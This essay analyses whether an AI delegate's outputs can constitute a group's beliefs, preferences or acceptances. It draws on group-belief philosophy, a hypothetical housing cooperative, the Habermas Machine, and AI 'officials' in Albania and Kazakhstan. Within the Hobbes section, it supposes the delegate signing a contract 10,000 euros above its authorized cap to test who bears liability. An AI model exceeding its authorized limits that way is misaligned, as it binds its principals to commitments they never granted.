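# Can an AI System Be an Authorized Proxy That Fixes a Group's Attitudes?

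## What it means to fix a group's view

A group attitude is a belief, acceptance, preference or intention that people ascribe to a group as a whole, not just to its individual members. People commonly say, for example, that the central bank believes interest rates should stay low, or that the tenants' association prefers the cheaper of two offers. Often the group holds the view because someone with the authority to settle it did so. When a board passes a resolution, the company has a view it didn't have before. People can also give an AI system the job of settling a group's view, which raises the question of whether its output can count as what the group believes, accepts or intends.

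Some people doubt that groups have attitudes, since a group has no brain and "the company believes" could always be a useful fiction. The entry *Collective Intentionality* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two main reasons against this view. We hold tobacco companies literally responsible for what they did, which seems to presuppose that they literally intended it. Talk of group attitudes also helps us predict and explain what organizations do, which would be odd if all of it were false. Neither reason is conclusive (false theories sometimes predict well), but whether groups have minds makes little difference here. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, doesn't assume that groups are agents, yet he finds a plain sense in which a chess club can commit itself to a claim through a spokesperson.

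### Summative and non-summative accounts

Suppose the board of a firm with 1,000 employees reads the order books, adopts the view that demand will fall next year, and cuts production. Most of the staff have never thought about next year's demand, and several people in sales expect it to rise. A journalist could correctly write that the company believes demand will fall, even though a survey of its employees would not support that claim.

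On a summative account, a group's view is a function of its members' views. In the simplest version, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Anthony Quinton, who defended this idea in 1975, argued that if the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws, that is because all or most industrial workers are. The account suits populations well. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, Christian List calls views that an observer computes from individual attitudes by some rule, such as a majority or an average, "aggregate attitudes". These attitudes need not play any role in the group's life, and a generation of teenagers can have them without doing anything together.

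The firm is a harder case for a summative account, and the usual repair is to count only the operative members, those whose joint acceptance, in their positions, settles what the group accepts. In the firm, the directors are operative on the forecast and the warehouse staff are not. The distinction comes from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. On a summative account that uses it, the company believes demand will fall because enough of its directors do. Such an account can also give operative members different weights. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, imagines ten operative members whose rules give an expert's opinion five points and anyone else's one. If two experts believe a claim and the eight others reject it, the claim gets ten points to eight, and the group holds an opinion that most of its operative members think false.

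On all of these versions, a group believes something only if at least one member does. Non-summative accounts drop that condition. Margaret Gilbert proposed the best-known of them in *Modelling collective belief* (1987). On her account, a group believes what its members jointly accept as the group's view, whatever they think in private.

*Group belief*, published by Oxford University Press, describes a case in which the two kinds of account lead to different conclusions. A philosophy department has to choose one more graduate student. After hours of discussion, all the members agree that Jane Smith is the most qualified applicant left. None of them believes this, but they think she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department then puts her forward as the most qualified, defends the claim to administrators and recruits her heavily. On a non-summative account,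 the department believes that she is the most qualified, which explains its conduct, whereas a summative account implies that it lacks this belief because none of its members holds it.

A group can arrive at a view that no member holds without any such calculation, merely by the way it counts votes. Ludwig's chess club has agreed to meet at the library on Friday nights if the place is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. The members vote on each condition separately, and the majority decides:

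| | Central place | Convenient time | Adequate facilities | All three conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the members | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Another third | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The remaining third | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The club | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each condition passes by two to one, so the club's official view is that the library meets all three, even though every member thinks it fails one of them.

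A group can also seem to lack a belief that all its members share. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is a company whose dress code committee and telephone committee happen to have the same members. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that the others think so. It still sounds wrong to say that the telephone committee has a view about spandex.

It is unclear how much such examples show, because Broncano-Berrocal warns that small changes in a story reverse the verdict. In his variant, a naked king appears before a dress code committee, a menacing guard asks whether the king's clothes are suitable for dinner, and everyone nods. The members have jointly accepted the claim, but few people would say that the committee believes it.

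If a summative account of belief is right, no output of an AI system can by itself make it true that a group believes something. Some member has to come to believe it, and the output can only help bring that about, as a consultant's report might. A non-summative account might allow the output to settle what the group believes. Many philosophers who deny that the group believes the claim in cases like the department's still allow that it accepts the claim, meaning that it adopts the claim as a premise for reasoning and action. So even if a summative account of belief is right, it remains open whether an AI system's output can fix what a group accepts.

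### Reporting, expressing and constituting an attitude

An output reports a group's attitude when it describes an attitude the group already has. A polling firm does this for an electorate, and software that summarizes a members' survey does it for a club. If the summary is wrong, the members' attitudes stay the same and someone should correct the summary. Reporting requires only accuracy, and a machine can be accurate.

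An output expresses an attitude when it presents an existing view to outsiders in the name of whoever holds it. Ludwig's example is a 2017 statement in which Kevin Lewis, a spokesman for Barack Obama, denied that Obama or any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Lewis was authorized to make the statement, and it committed Obama roughly as if he had made it himself. An equally accurate statement from a stranger with the same information would have committed only the stranger.

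The stranger lacks a standing that we can describe with three terms, which Ludwig's example of a house sale illustrates. A principal is the person or group on whose behalf a proxy speaks or acts. In the sale, the principal is an owner who is out of the country on the day of closing. A proxy is one whose authorized act counts as the principal's act. The woman who signs the closing papers for the owner is his proxy, because her signature closes his sale. Authorization is the act or standing arrangement by which a principal makes another's words or decisions count as its own. The owner authorizes her with a power of attorney, while a company usually relies on a standing arrangement, such as the one that lets a manager offer someone a job.

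An output constitutes an attitude when the group has the attitude because of the output. For example, when a judge sentences a defendant in the right circumstances, her words impose the sentence rather than describe one that already exists. Broncano-Berrocal gives a version for group views, adapted from the philosopher Brian Epstein. Suppose the rules of the US Supreme Court provide that when the Chief Justice assigns a case to a justice, that justice's opinion becomes the opinion of the Court. Justice Scalia, who has no power to assign cases, emails his colleagues to put Justice Thomas in charge of a case. Chief Justice Roberts assigns the same case to Justice Kagan. Thomas and Kagan both publish opinions, but under these rules only Kagan's is the opinion of the Court, regardless of which is better argued.

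The full question about AI systems arises only when an output constitutes a group's attitude. When a system merely reports or expresses a view, one can check the output against the view, which exists without it. The people who formed that view can still defend or change it. When the output constitutes the view, one can ask whether it was wise or within the powers the group granted, but not whether it got the group's view right, because there was no earlier view to check it against. Whether it counts as the group's view then depends on the authorization, and on whether an AI system can be authorized at all.

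In practice, the difference between expressing a view and constituting it is a matter of degree. A spokesperson who reads out a prepared text only expresses her principal's view. One who works from general guidelines has to answer questions that her principal never foresaw, and the principal may have had no view on some of them. Ludwig observes that reporters tend to attribute remarks at such a press conference to the spokesperson, which suggests that they hesitate to credit the principal with every sentence. An AI system in a live negotiation would constantly face unforeseen questions.

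### Saying something and holding it

A group can also publicly commit itself to a claim it does not believe. The standard example is a slightly fictionalized Philip Morris, which the philosopher Jennifer Lackey uses to argue against joint acceptance accounts, on which a group believes whatever its operative members jointly accept. All the directors believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and the company prints this in its advertising. Joint acceptance accounts imply that Philip Morris believes its own advertisements. It is far more natural to say that the company is lying, which requires it to believe the opposite of what it says.

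The objection is strong, and it also applies to the philosophy department, whose members told the administration something none of them believed in order to get an application through, which looks rather like a lie too. The chess club is a better example for the non-summative side, since its members deceive nobody. Under Ludwig's test, a group is sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting in accordance with what it asserts. The chess club meets this test because it will in fact meet at the library. For the tobacco company, the result would depend on how the directors act when no customer is looking, for instance whether they set money aside for cancer lawsuits.

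A spokesperson can sincerely say something on a group's behalf that the group does not believe. Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, discusses an administrator of the US Environmental Protection Agency who announced in 2019, on taking the job, that climate change was not a top environmental crisis. He had the authority to speak for the agency, so the claim was the agency's. But it contradicted what the agency's scientists had written for years, and he had no new evidence. Hormio concludes that the agency lied, whatever the administrator believed. One may hesitate to call it a lie if nobody involved meant to deceive, but her more basic point still holds that authority to speak for a group does not include the power to change what the group believes. On her account, a group believes a claim only if a significant proportion of the relevant operative members, in their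 roles, believe it or something close enough to accept it.

Groups also hold views they have never stated. Hormio imagines a stationery company whose products have avoided controversial images for years. The company believes that "cute is better than political," although no one ever discussed it in a meeting.

An AI system's permission to speak for a group establishes only what the group has said. To show that the group also holds the view, one needs either evidence that it held the view beforehand or a further grant of the power to decide what the group's view is.

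### A housing cooperative and its AI delegate

An invented example illustrates these distinctions. A housing cooperative of 40 households votes, 31 to 9, to let an AI delegate negotiate its heating contract and state its position on heating. An AI delegate is an AI system assigned to speak, negotiate or decide for a group or for its members. This one is allowed to commit the cooperative to at most 60,000 euros a year, an average of 1,500 euros per household. A board of five instructs the delegate and can suspend it.

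The principal is the cooperative, including the nine households that voted no. The delegate's role varies from one message to the next. If it surveys the households and tells the board that most of them care more about price than about the source of the heat, it is reporting their views. If the board decides against a gas contract and the delegate tells a supplier, it is expressing the cooperative's view. The supplier might then offer a choice between a fixed and a variable price, which neither the households nor the board has considered. If the delegate replies that the cooperative prefers the fixed price, there is no existing preference to report or express. Either the reply itself gives the cooperative that preference, or the reply is untrue.

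One worry about saying that the reply gave the cooperative its preference concerns accountability. If the fixed price turns out to be a bad bargain, the households will want someone to answer for the choice, but there may be nobody who can fittingly be made to do so. Philosophers call this an accountability gap. Another worry concerns revocability. The board can suspend the delegate, but the supplier may by then have relied on the reply, and the cooperative may not be able to take back a view as easily as it can switch off a system.

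The worry about authorship is that a collective view may bind the members without being their own doing. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, argues that a group can act as an agent under the guidance of an authorized spokesperson only if its members knowingly go along with the arrangement. He adds that they may do so unwillingly, like workers who sign up with a company because the alternative is starvation. The nine households that voted against the delegate may be going along unwillingly too. The other 31 chose the delegate, but none of them chose the fixed price.

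## Establishing what the system has been given to do

The cooperative's resolution lets the delegate negotiate, but it leaves open how much the delegate decides. Writing letters for the board to approve and picking the tariff are both negotiating in some sense, but only a system that picks the tariff itself could be fixing the cooperative's view.

### Four jobs

In drafting, the system writes a text that becomes the group's only when members adopt it. The board might ask the delegate for a statement on gas heating, change two sentences and vote to adopt it. In voicing, the system communicates a decision that people have already made, such as the board's refusal of gas.

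A system can also stand in for individual members, giving the opinion, ranking or vote that each member would otherwise have given. Some procedure then combines these inputs into a result. For example, each of the 40 households could have its own agent vote on tariffs. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which agents write opinions and rank statements for absent users.

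The last job is settling the group's position. When the system does this, its output is the position, and nobody votes on it or approves it. An example would be the delegate's reply that the cooperative prefers a fixed price. Since one system can do all four jobs in an afternoon, it makes more sense to classify its outputs than the system itself.

### A counterfactual test

An AI system's output settled a group's attitude if the opposite output would have given the group the opposite attitude without any further human action. This test assumes that everything people did beforehand, such as passing rules, voting and giving instructions, stays the same.

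Suppose the board has refused gas and the delegate mistakenly tells the supplier that the cooperative wants it. The board may have trouble undoing the mistake, especially if the supplier relies on the message, but the cooperative still doesn't want gas. So a system that only voices decisions doesn't settle them. A system that only drafts statements doesn't settle them either. If the board hasn't voted yet, the cooperative has no position on gas, whether the delegate drafts a statement for it or against it.

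When agents vote on behalf of households, the answer depends on how many of their votes one reverses. If the agents vote 31 to 9 for a fixed price, reversing one vote leaves the majority intact, so no single agent settled the cooperative's preference. The fixed price loses its majority only if at least eleven of the 31 agents switch. But if all 40 agents run on the same model, one quirk of that model could switch eleven votes at once. It would then be fair to say the model settled the preference, provided no household checks what its agent does.

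The delegate's reply about the fixed price is the clearest case. If the delegate had asked for a variable price instead, the cooperative's preference, if it has one, would have been for a variable price.

The test can't show that the delegate had the authority to choose a tariff. But if we assume it did, we can use the test to see whether anything else keeps the output from counting as the group's view.

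### The Habermas Machine

A team based mainly at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, a well-documented drafting system, to write statements that people with differing views can endorse. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In total, 5,734 adults living in the UK took part in their experiments, typically in groups of five.

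Each participant first spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. The machine drafted several group statements from these opinions. The participants rated and ranked the drafts, and a ranked-choice count determined the winner. Each participant then wrote a private critique of the winning draft, the machine used the critiques to write new drafts, and the participants ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the winners of the two rounds. The process took about 15 minutes per question. The participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

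To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as its mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time, a modest margin over people who were not professional mediators. The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly they summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

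The critiques improved the drafts. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. This might only mean that people like a text better after they have put work into it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 participants write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, one of which had no access to the critiques. The participants gave higher ranks to the statements that used their critiques.

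The machine only drafted statements in these experiments, because a group endorsed a statement only through its members' own ratings and rankings. A statement that most members opposed would presumably have lost, but the experiments are only indirect evidence for that, since the researchers trained the machine to write statements that people would like.

A drafting system can still change minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points after people used the machine, and it didn't change among 372 participants who only read each other's opinions. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, selected to be representative of the UK population, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. A machine that leaned to one side might therefore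 shift a group's opinions even if people cast every vote. The researchers looked for this effect and found no significant link between which way the statements leaned and which way opinions moved. The revised statements gave minority opinions slightly more weight than their share of the group, 36% against 29%. These results are reassuring about this machine, but they don't cover one that an operator has tuned to favor a side.

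The machine also stands in for members in a small way. One language model writes many candidate statements, and another predicts from each participant's written opinion how that person would rank them. The machine then combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes. In the experiments, this simulated election only narrowed down the drafts, and the participants then ranked the top ones themselves. If a group skipped the real vote to save time, the predicted rankings would decide its statement, and the same software would go from drafting statements to standing in for the members.

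Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, want the system to draft proposals that the participants can criticize, refine and finally approve or reject. They don't intend it to produce binding policies on its own. They mention neighborhood associations as a practical setting, so something like the housing cooperative would be a natural user.

They also discuss much larger groups. In their example, 1,000 residents divide into 100 tables of ten. The machine finds a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all the clusters together. Residents can inspect the statements at every level. But the 2026 paper concedes that a statement condensing 1,000 opinions is already hard to evaluate. For instance, it is hard to tell whether the statement rests on opinions that nobody expressed. In a group that large, many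 people would probably be approving a text they had no practical way to check.

### When members approve every draft unread

Suppose the delegate drafts 50 letters a year for the cooperative, and the board approves them all without opening them. On a literal reading of the test, the delegate is only drafting, because no letter counts until the board approves it. But the board would also have approved a letter that took the opposite position.

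There is some reason to still call this drafting, since the board has kept the power to refuse and could start reading the letters at any time. People who sign a document unread usually can't disown it afterwards, and it seems right that the cooperative can't disown the letters either. But nobody on the board formed any view about the letters' contents, so it would be misleading to tell the supplier that they reflect the board's judgment.

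It also helps to ask whether the opposite output would have led to the opposite attitude, given how people would really have responded. The original test shows who has the last word under the rules, and this one shows whether anybody is using it. The results can also differ in the other direction. For example, the rules might let the delegate's statements stand unless the board objects within two days. The delegate then settles the cooperative's position under the rules, but an attentive board would have noticed the opposite statement and objected.

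| | The board checks every output | The board checks nothing |
|---|---|---|
| An output needs the board's approval | Drafting | Drafting under the rules, settling in practice |
| An output stands unless the board objects | Settling under the rules, with a working check | Settling |

To tell which column a group is in, one can check whether the board has ever changed a draft, or how many minutes usually pass between a draft's arrival and its approval. Either is more informative than a record of 50 approvals out of 50, because a board would also approve every letter if all the letters were good. The chair could also slip in a letter that contradicts a known decision and see whether anyone notices.

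Most real boards are somewhere in between. A board that looks only at the price would catch a wrong price but miss a clause that ties the cooperative to one supplier for ten years. The board has then decided the price, but in practice the delegate has decided the length of the contract.

### AI systems with official titles

A system's official title is a poor guide to which job it has. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, a chatbot from the government's online services portal, as a minister. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) gave its main function as managing and awarding all public contracts. With that function, Diella would settle which bidders the state chose. If its output had named a different bidder, the state would have chosen that bidder without any official having to do anything.

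There is no sign that this has happened. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that by February 2026 Rama was saying that the government did not delegate final decisions to Diella and used it to process data quickly. In August, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported his view that Diella would "eventually" help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. Its staff had only just finished writing the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

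The German broadcaster DW points out that Diella has no signature. An analyst quoted in Kosovo Online's *Avatar modeled after an actress becomes part of the Albanian cabinet* says that officials make the final procurement decisions and sign off on them. Diella's visible work as a minister has been closer to voicing. When parliament approved Rama's cabinet, two large screens showed a video in which the avatar promised decisions free of favoritism and corruption. Whoever wrote the words, the video was a recording, so people could check it before they played it.

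If Diella begins to evaluate tenders, its job will depend on what officials do with the evaluations. An official who compares the bids herself and uses Diella's ranking as a starting point treats the ranking as a draft. An official who approves whichever bidder Diella ranks first is in the same position as the board that approves letters without reading them.

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, made an AI system called SKAI an independent, voting member of its board of directors. Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalization, said that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven agenda items (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). According to Ospanov, SKAI produced a conclusion on each item, which determined its vote. It voted in favor of practically every item, as did the other directors.

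SKAI doesn't quite fit any of the four jobs. Its vote is counted, as the vote of a household's agent would be, but it doesn't stand in for an absent director. Assuming that a majority decides, the motions that every other director supported would have passed however SKAI voted. Its vote could settle a motion only if the other directors were almost evenly split. SKAI's conclusions may matter more than its votes. If the human directors read them before voting and find them convincing, SKAI could change many outcomes, but the directors' own votes would still decide them.

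It is also doubtful whether SKAI's vote counts. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator wrote to an association of minority shareholders that, under the country's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person can sit on a board of directors. The regulator added that the rule applies to state-owned companies too. If the regulator is right, SKAI's conclusions are in effect advice that the human directors can follow or ignore.

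### Belief or acceptance

Acceptance is the easiest attitude for a group to delegate to a system. The cooperative could resolve to plan its budget around whatever price forecast the delegate produces. If the delegate forecasts a rise of 8%, the cooperative accepts that figure as a premise, and the treasurer can use it even if she privately expects 3%. A group also seems able to delegate an intention, since it forms one by deciding what to do and can let a system make that decision. The preference for a fixed price seems delegable too, at least if a preference is just the ranking the cooperative uses to choose between offers.

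Belief is more difficult, because to believe something is to take it to be true, and people can't do that at will. If someone offered the treasurer 1,000 euros to believe that heating prices will fall, she could say that they will, or plan as if they will, but she couldn't start believing it to collect the money.

This is the basis of a well-known objection to Margaret Gilbert's account of group belief. Her later work describes such a belief as a joint commitment to believe something "as a body," which the members impose on themselves together and can only rescind together. Townsend's *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) discusses one of her examples. Roz personally thinks that war is never justified. Mark says forcefully that a defensive war can be, and Roz agrees to avoid an argument. On Gilbert's account, the two now collectively believe that a defensive war is justifiable,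 even if Mark didn't mean what he said either. Each owes it to the other to speak accordingly. Roz can still disagree, but she has to begin with something like "I personally don't believe that."

Critics such as Wray and Meijers reply that Roz and Mark have only accepted the claim, because they chose to adopt it and Roz agreed for a reason unrelated to its truth. If the critics are right, a cooperative doesn't come to believe its delegate's forecast just by adopting it in a resolution.

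Gilbert answers that the critics confuse the members with the group. Roz's wish to avoid an argument helped to cause the group's belief, but it isn't the group's reason for the belief. Roz and Mark each chose to go along, but it doesn't follow that they believed something at will as a group. Another of her examples makes this more convincing. Three allied states believe that bombing a country will achieve their goal. Their representatives now each want the bombing to stop for private reasons, but in their meeting they discuss whether it is working and conclude that it is just as likely to have the opposite effect. The alliance gives up its belief for a reason that bears on whether the belief is true, whatever the representatives' private motives.

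Townsend agrees with Gilbert about the alliance but not about Roz and Mark. He thinks Gilbert is wrong about what the members commit themselves to. People can commit themselves to having a belief because it would be useful, without coming to have it. He proposes instead that a group believes a claim if and only if its members are jointly committed to the claim as true. They have to settle whether it is true and afterwards answer challenges with reasons that bear on its truth. The three representatives settled such a question, but Roz and Mark apparently didn't.

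Gilbert's replies make delegated belief look more plausible than it first seems. The households may have delegated the forecast merely to save time, but the forecast itself may still rest on good evidence about fuel markets. It would be different if the board had told the delegate to adopt whichever forecast helps most in bargaining. On Townsend's account, the remaining difficulty is whether members who leave a question to a system have settled it themselves. Perhaps they have, just as a patient settles whether her wrist is broken by asking a doctor she trusts.

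But then the group's belief depends largely on its trust in the delegate. One proposal in this debate is that a group believes the result of a procedure only if its operative members think the procedure is reliable. A resolution can't guarantee that they do. The board could vote to plan on the delegate's forecasts because they are free, while every director thinks they are no better than guesses. It would then be natural to say that the cooperative accepts the forecasts, but odd to say that it believes them. So the critics seem right that authorization alone is not enough for belief, even if a group that trusts its delegate may come to believe what the delegate tells it.

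The Habermas Machine's results fit this distinction too. Tessler and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, treat common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. In the 2024 experiments, participants said in two thirds of the rounds that the final group statement best expressed their current view. In the other third, they still preferred their own original opinion, even though they had helped choose the statement.

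For a heating contract, acceptance is usually enough. The supplier needs to know which offer the cooperative will act on, and the treasurer needs a figure for the budget. If the delegate forecasts that prices will rise by 8%, the minutes can safely record that the cooperative is planning on 8%. Anyone who wants to write that the cooperative believes prices will rise by 8% should first find out whether the board has any confidence in the forecast.

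## Finding the act that authorizes the system

When the delegate tells the supplier that the cooperative prefers a fixed price, that answer settles what the cooperative prefers only if someone has given the delegate the power to settle it. The vote of 31 to 9 is the obvious candidate for the act that gave the delegate this power. Philosophers disagree about how a vote can give anyone such power, so they also disagree about whether the vote binds the nine households that voted no and whether a machine can receive the power.

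Garibay Garcia (2025), in *Authority and group assertion*, argues that people make an assertion for a group only when they exercise an authority to assert on its behalf. He means this to cover both a spokesperson and a research team that writes a paper together. If he is right, we still need to know where that authority comes from. Hobbes, Tuomela, Gilbert and Pettit each give an answer that also bears on the further power to settle what a group thinks.

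### Hobbes on authors and actors

The oldest answer is in chapter 16 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. Neither of Hobbes's two earlier versions of his political theory has a counterpart to this chapter, according to *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007).

Hobbes borrows his terms from the theater. An actor speaks and acts in someone else's name. The author owns those words and actions, much as people own goods. Authority is the right to do something, and an actor acts by authority when whoever has that right has commissioned or licensed him. An agreement he makes by authority binds the author as if the author had made it himself, but only within the limits of the commission.

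An author in this sense is whoever is bound by an act, even if they didn't think of it or agree with it. In Ludwig's house sale, the absent owner is the author of the signature, though someone else signed. Likewise, the cooperative could be the author of the delegate's reply about the fixed price, though nobody in it foresaw the question.

When Hobbes discusses inanimate things, he treats them as things that people represent. A rector can represent a church, and an overseer a bridge. The bridge can't authorize its overseer, so he needs authority from the people who own or govern it. Hobbes says much the same about children and people who have lost their reason, whom a guardian can represent. Even a pagan god, which he considers nothing, could hold property through officers the state appointed.

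The delegate's case reverses the bridge's, because here a machine represents people. The chapter doesn't directly rule this out. A bridge can't be an author, presumably because it has no rights to pass on, but an actor needs no rights of its own, since the author supplies them. Without rights of its own, though, the delegate can't authorize anyone in its own name. If it hands part of the negotiation to a second AI system, that system acts by authority only if the cooperative's commission allows the handover.

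A stronger reason for doubt is that Hobbes makes actors liable in a way that a machine can't be. If an actor only pretends to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone. Suppose the AI delegate signs a contract for 70,000 euros a year, 10,000 more than the cooperative allowed. Under Hobbes's rule, a human negotiator who did this would have to fulfill the contract himself. The AI delegate has no money, and nobody can hold it to a promise, so the supplier would have no counterparty.

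The delegate can therefore bind the households when it has authority, but it can't be bound in their place when it doesn't. The households mainly need it to be able to bind them, but the supplier has more reason to worry. Hobbes warns that anyone who deals with an actor without knowing his authority does so at his own peril, and that a person who asks for proof and gets none is no longer bound. The supplier could ask for a copy of the resolution, and also ask the company that runs the delegate to act as what Hobbes calls a surety, someone who promises to perform if another party fails to.

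So far the author has been a single person or body. For Hobbes, a crowd cannot authorize anyone as a unit, because it becomes one person only when it has one representative, and this requires the consent "of every one of that multitude in particular." The 40 households are therefore 40 authors with a common actor. If they limit what the actor may do, none of them owns any action beyond those limits.

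Read strictly, this counts against the vote, because nine households didn't consent. Hobbes does have a majority rule, but it applies when the representative is itself an assembly. The majority's voice then counts as the voice of all. He reasons that the smaller side cancels an equal number of votes on the larger side, leaving the rest uncontradicted. In the cooperative, the nine votes against would cancel nine of the 31 in favor and leave 22. He objects to giving every member a veto, because an assembly with that rule often can't speak when it matters most.

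The vote can therefore bind the nine if all 40 households had earlier made the general meeting their representative. They presumably did so when they joined, if the bylaws let a majority decide. On this account, authorizing the delegate takes two acts, and the vote depends on the earlier, unanimous one. A dispute about the delegate's authority could easily depend on the bylaws rather than the resolution. For example, 31 votes out of 40 (77.5%) would meet a two-thirds or three-quarters requirement, but not a rule that every household must agree before an outsider may commit the cooperative.

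### Tuomela's positional account

Each of Hobbes's households gives the representative some authority of its own. Raimo Tuomela's positional account, in *Group beliefs* (Tuomela 1992), instead starts from the positions that a group's rules create. It explains positional authority, which is the power to settle a group's attitude because of one's position in the group, not one's personal qualities.

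As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the account, a group believes a claim, in its particular social and normative circumstances, if and only if it has operative members who meet these conditions together with the rest of the group:

1. The operative members, while performing the tasks of their positions and exercising the group's system of authority, intentionally and jointly accept the claim as the group's view. Because they have exercised that authority, they ought to go on accepting it.
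2. The operative members mutually believe that they have done this.
3. As a result, the full-fledged and adequately informed non-operative members tend to accept the claim tacitly, as members of the group, or at least ought to.
4. The group as a whole mutually believes that this is so.

Roughly, people mutually believe something when each believes it and believes that the others do. The account only requires the group to accept something, so "believes" is a loose word for what the group does. The circumstances include the rules that determine who is operative, which can be formal, like bylaws, or informal.

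The cooperative clearly meets the conditions when the board refuses gas. The five directors accept at a meeting that the cooperative doesn't want gas, each knows the others have accepted it, and the households know they ought to go along. But the delegate has no apartment or vote. It isn't a member, so a condition about operative members seems to exclude it.

However, Tuomela's 1992 paper describes joint acceptance by the members "or their representatives," acting in their right positions, which seems to leave room for outsiders. If a housing cooperative puts a property manager who lives elsewhere in charge of repairs and she chooses a plumber, the choice seems to be the cooperative's. It would be odd if that depended on whether she also had an apartment in the building.

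Membership is probably less of an obstacle than the requirement that whoever holds the position intentionally accept the claim. After choosing the fixed price, the delegate does something like accepting a claim, since it writes its later letters on the assumption that the cooperative prefers that price. It is less clear that the delegate does so intentionally, or that "it ought to continue" could be true of software. And if it sends the reply alone, nobody accepts the claim jointly with it.

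The cooperative could avoid these problems by keeping the five directors as its operative members and treating the delegate as their instrument. Suppose the board resolves in advance to accept whichever tariff the delegate chooses. When the delegate chooses the fixed price, the directors don't know about it yet and have accepted only the general claim that the cooperative prefers whatever the delegate chooses.

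On a strict reading, this isn't enough, because the cooperative gets its preference only when the directors learn of the choice and go along with it. Until then the delegate's reply would be only a draft, and for some hours the supplier would have a statement of a preference the cooperative didn't yet have. On a looser reading, it is enough that the directors have accepted the general claim and would apply it if the case came up. The looser reading seems closer to how organizations work. If a company's board approves a pricing formula and the formula produces new prices overnight, those are the company's prices, even though no director has seen them.

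The looser reading still requires the households to know what the delegate's job is. They can hardly believe that they ought to accept the delegate's choices if they think the directors make those choices. A board that secretly let a system choose the tariffs, while telling the households that the directors had compared the offers themselves, would fail this requirement even if every choice was good.

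Deborah Tollefsen, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia's entry, objects that the account is circular because it explains what it is for a group to have a view by saying that certain people accept something as the group's view. Tuomela replies that he is stating when it is true that a group has a view, not analyzing the concept. The circularity matters little in practice, because one doesn't need a theory of group belief to check the minutes and see whether the board adopted something as the cooperative's position.

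### Gilbert's non-basic joint commitments

Gilbert puts less weight on positions and more on what people have committed themselves to. *Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015) begins with one person, Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. She has made a mistake even if she chose the café on a whim, because her decision stands until she changes her mind. A joint commitment constrains its parties in a similar way.

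In the basic case, each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and it is common knowledge among them that everyone has done so. For example, if Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says yes, each gains the standing to demand that the other dance and to rebuke the other for walking off.

In non-basic cases, an earlier joint commitment lets one or some of the parties create a new commitment for all of them. In Gilbert's example, Jane tells her husband Tom, "You decide where we go," and he says, "Okay!" If Tom then picks Rome, they are both committed to Rome, although Jane never expressed readiness to go there in particular.

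The cooperative's vote fits this pattern well. When the households joined, they presumably committed to abide by the votes of the general meeting. That background commitment lets 31 of them commit all 40 to treating the delegate's replies about heating as the cooperative's own. The other nine are bound too, even though they expressed no readiness for this. On Gilbert's account, people can enter a joint commitment under coercion, so even a household that joined only because it could find no other apartment is a party to it.

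The difficulty comes at the next step, when the delegate's reply is supposed to commit the households to preferring the fixed price. Gilbert describes the power to create a new commitment as belonging to "a single party or proper subset of the parties." Tom is a party to the commitment he creates. His choice binds him as well as Jane, and she can rebuke him if he books a hotel in Venice instead. The delegate is not a party to any commitment with the households, and it won't use the heating.

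Suppose that Jane and Tom let Jane's sister, who isn't coming along, choose their destination, and she picks Rome. Surely they are now committed to Rome, and either can complain if the other books Venice. Now suppose that they toss a coin instead, with heads for Rome and tails for Venice, and it lands heads. They are just as committed, and either can complain in the same way. Jane and Tom committed themselves when they agreed to follow the result of the toss, which then determined the destination. Nobody would say that the coin created the commitment. The toss was a decision rule, a procedure such as a lottery or a formula whose result a group has agreed in advance to treat as settled.

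On one view, the sister is like the coin. Gilbert holds that the people bound by a joint commitment impose it through their own wills. The sister's will isn't one of these, however carefully she thinks about the trip. The same would then be true of the delegate. It wouldn't matter whether an AI system has a will, because any will it had would be an outsider's.

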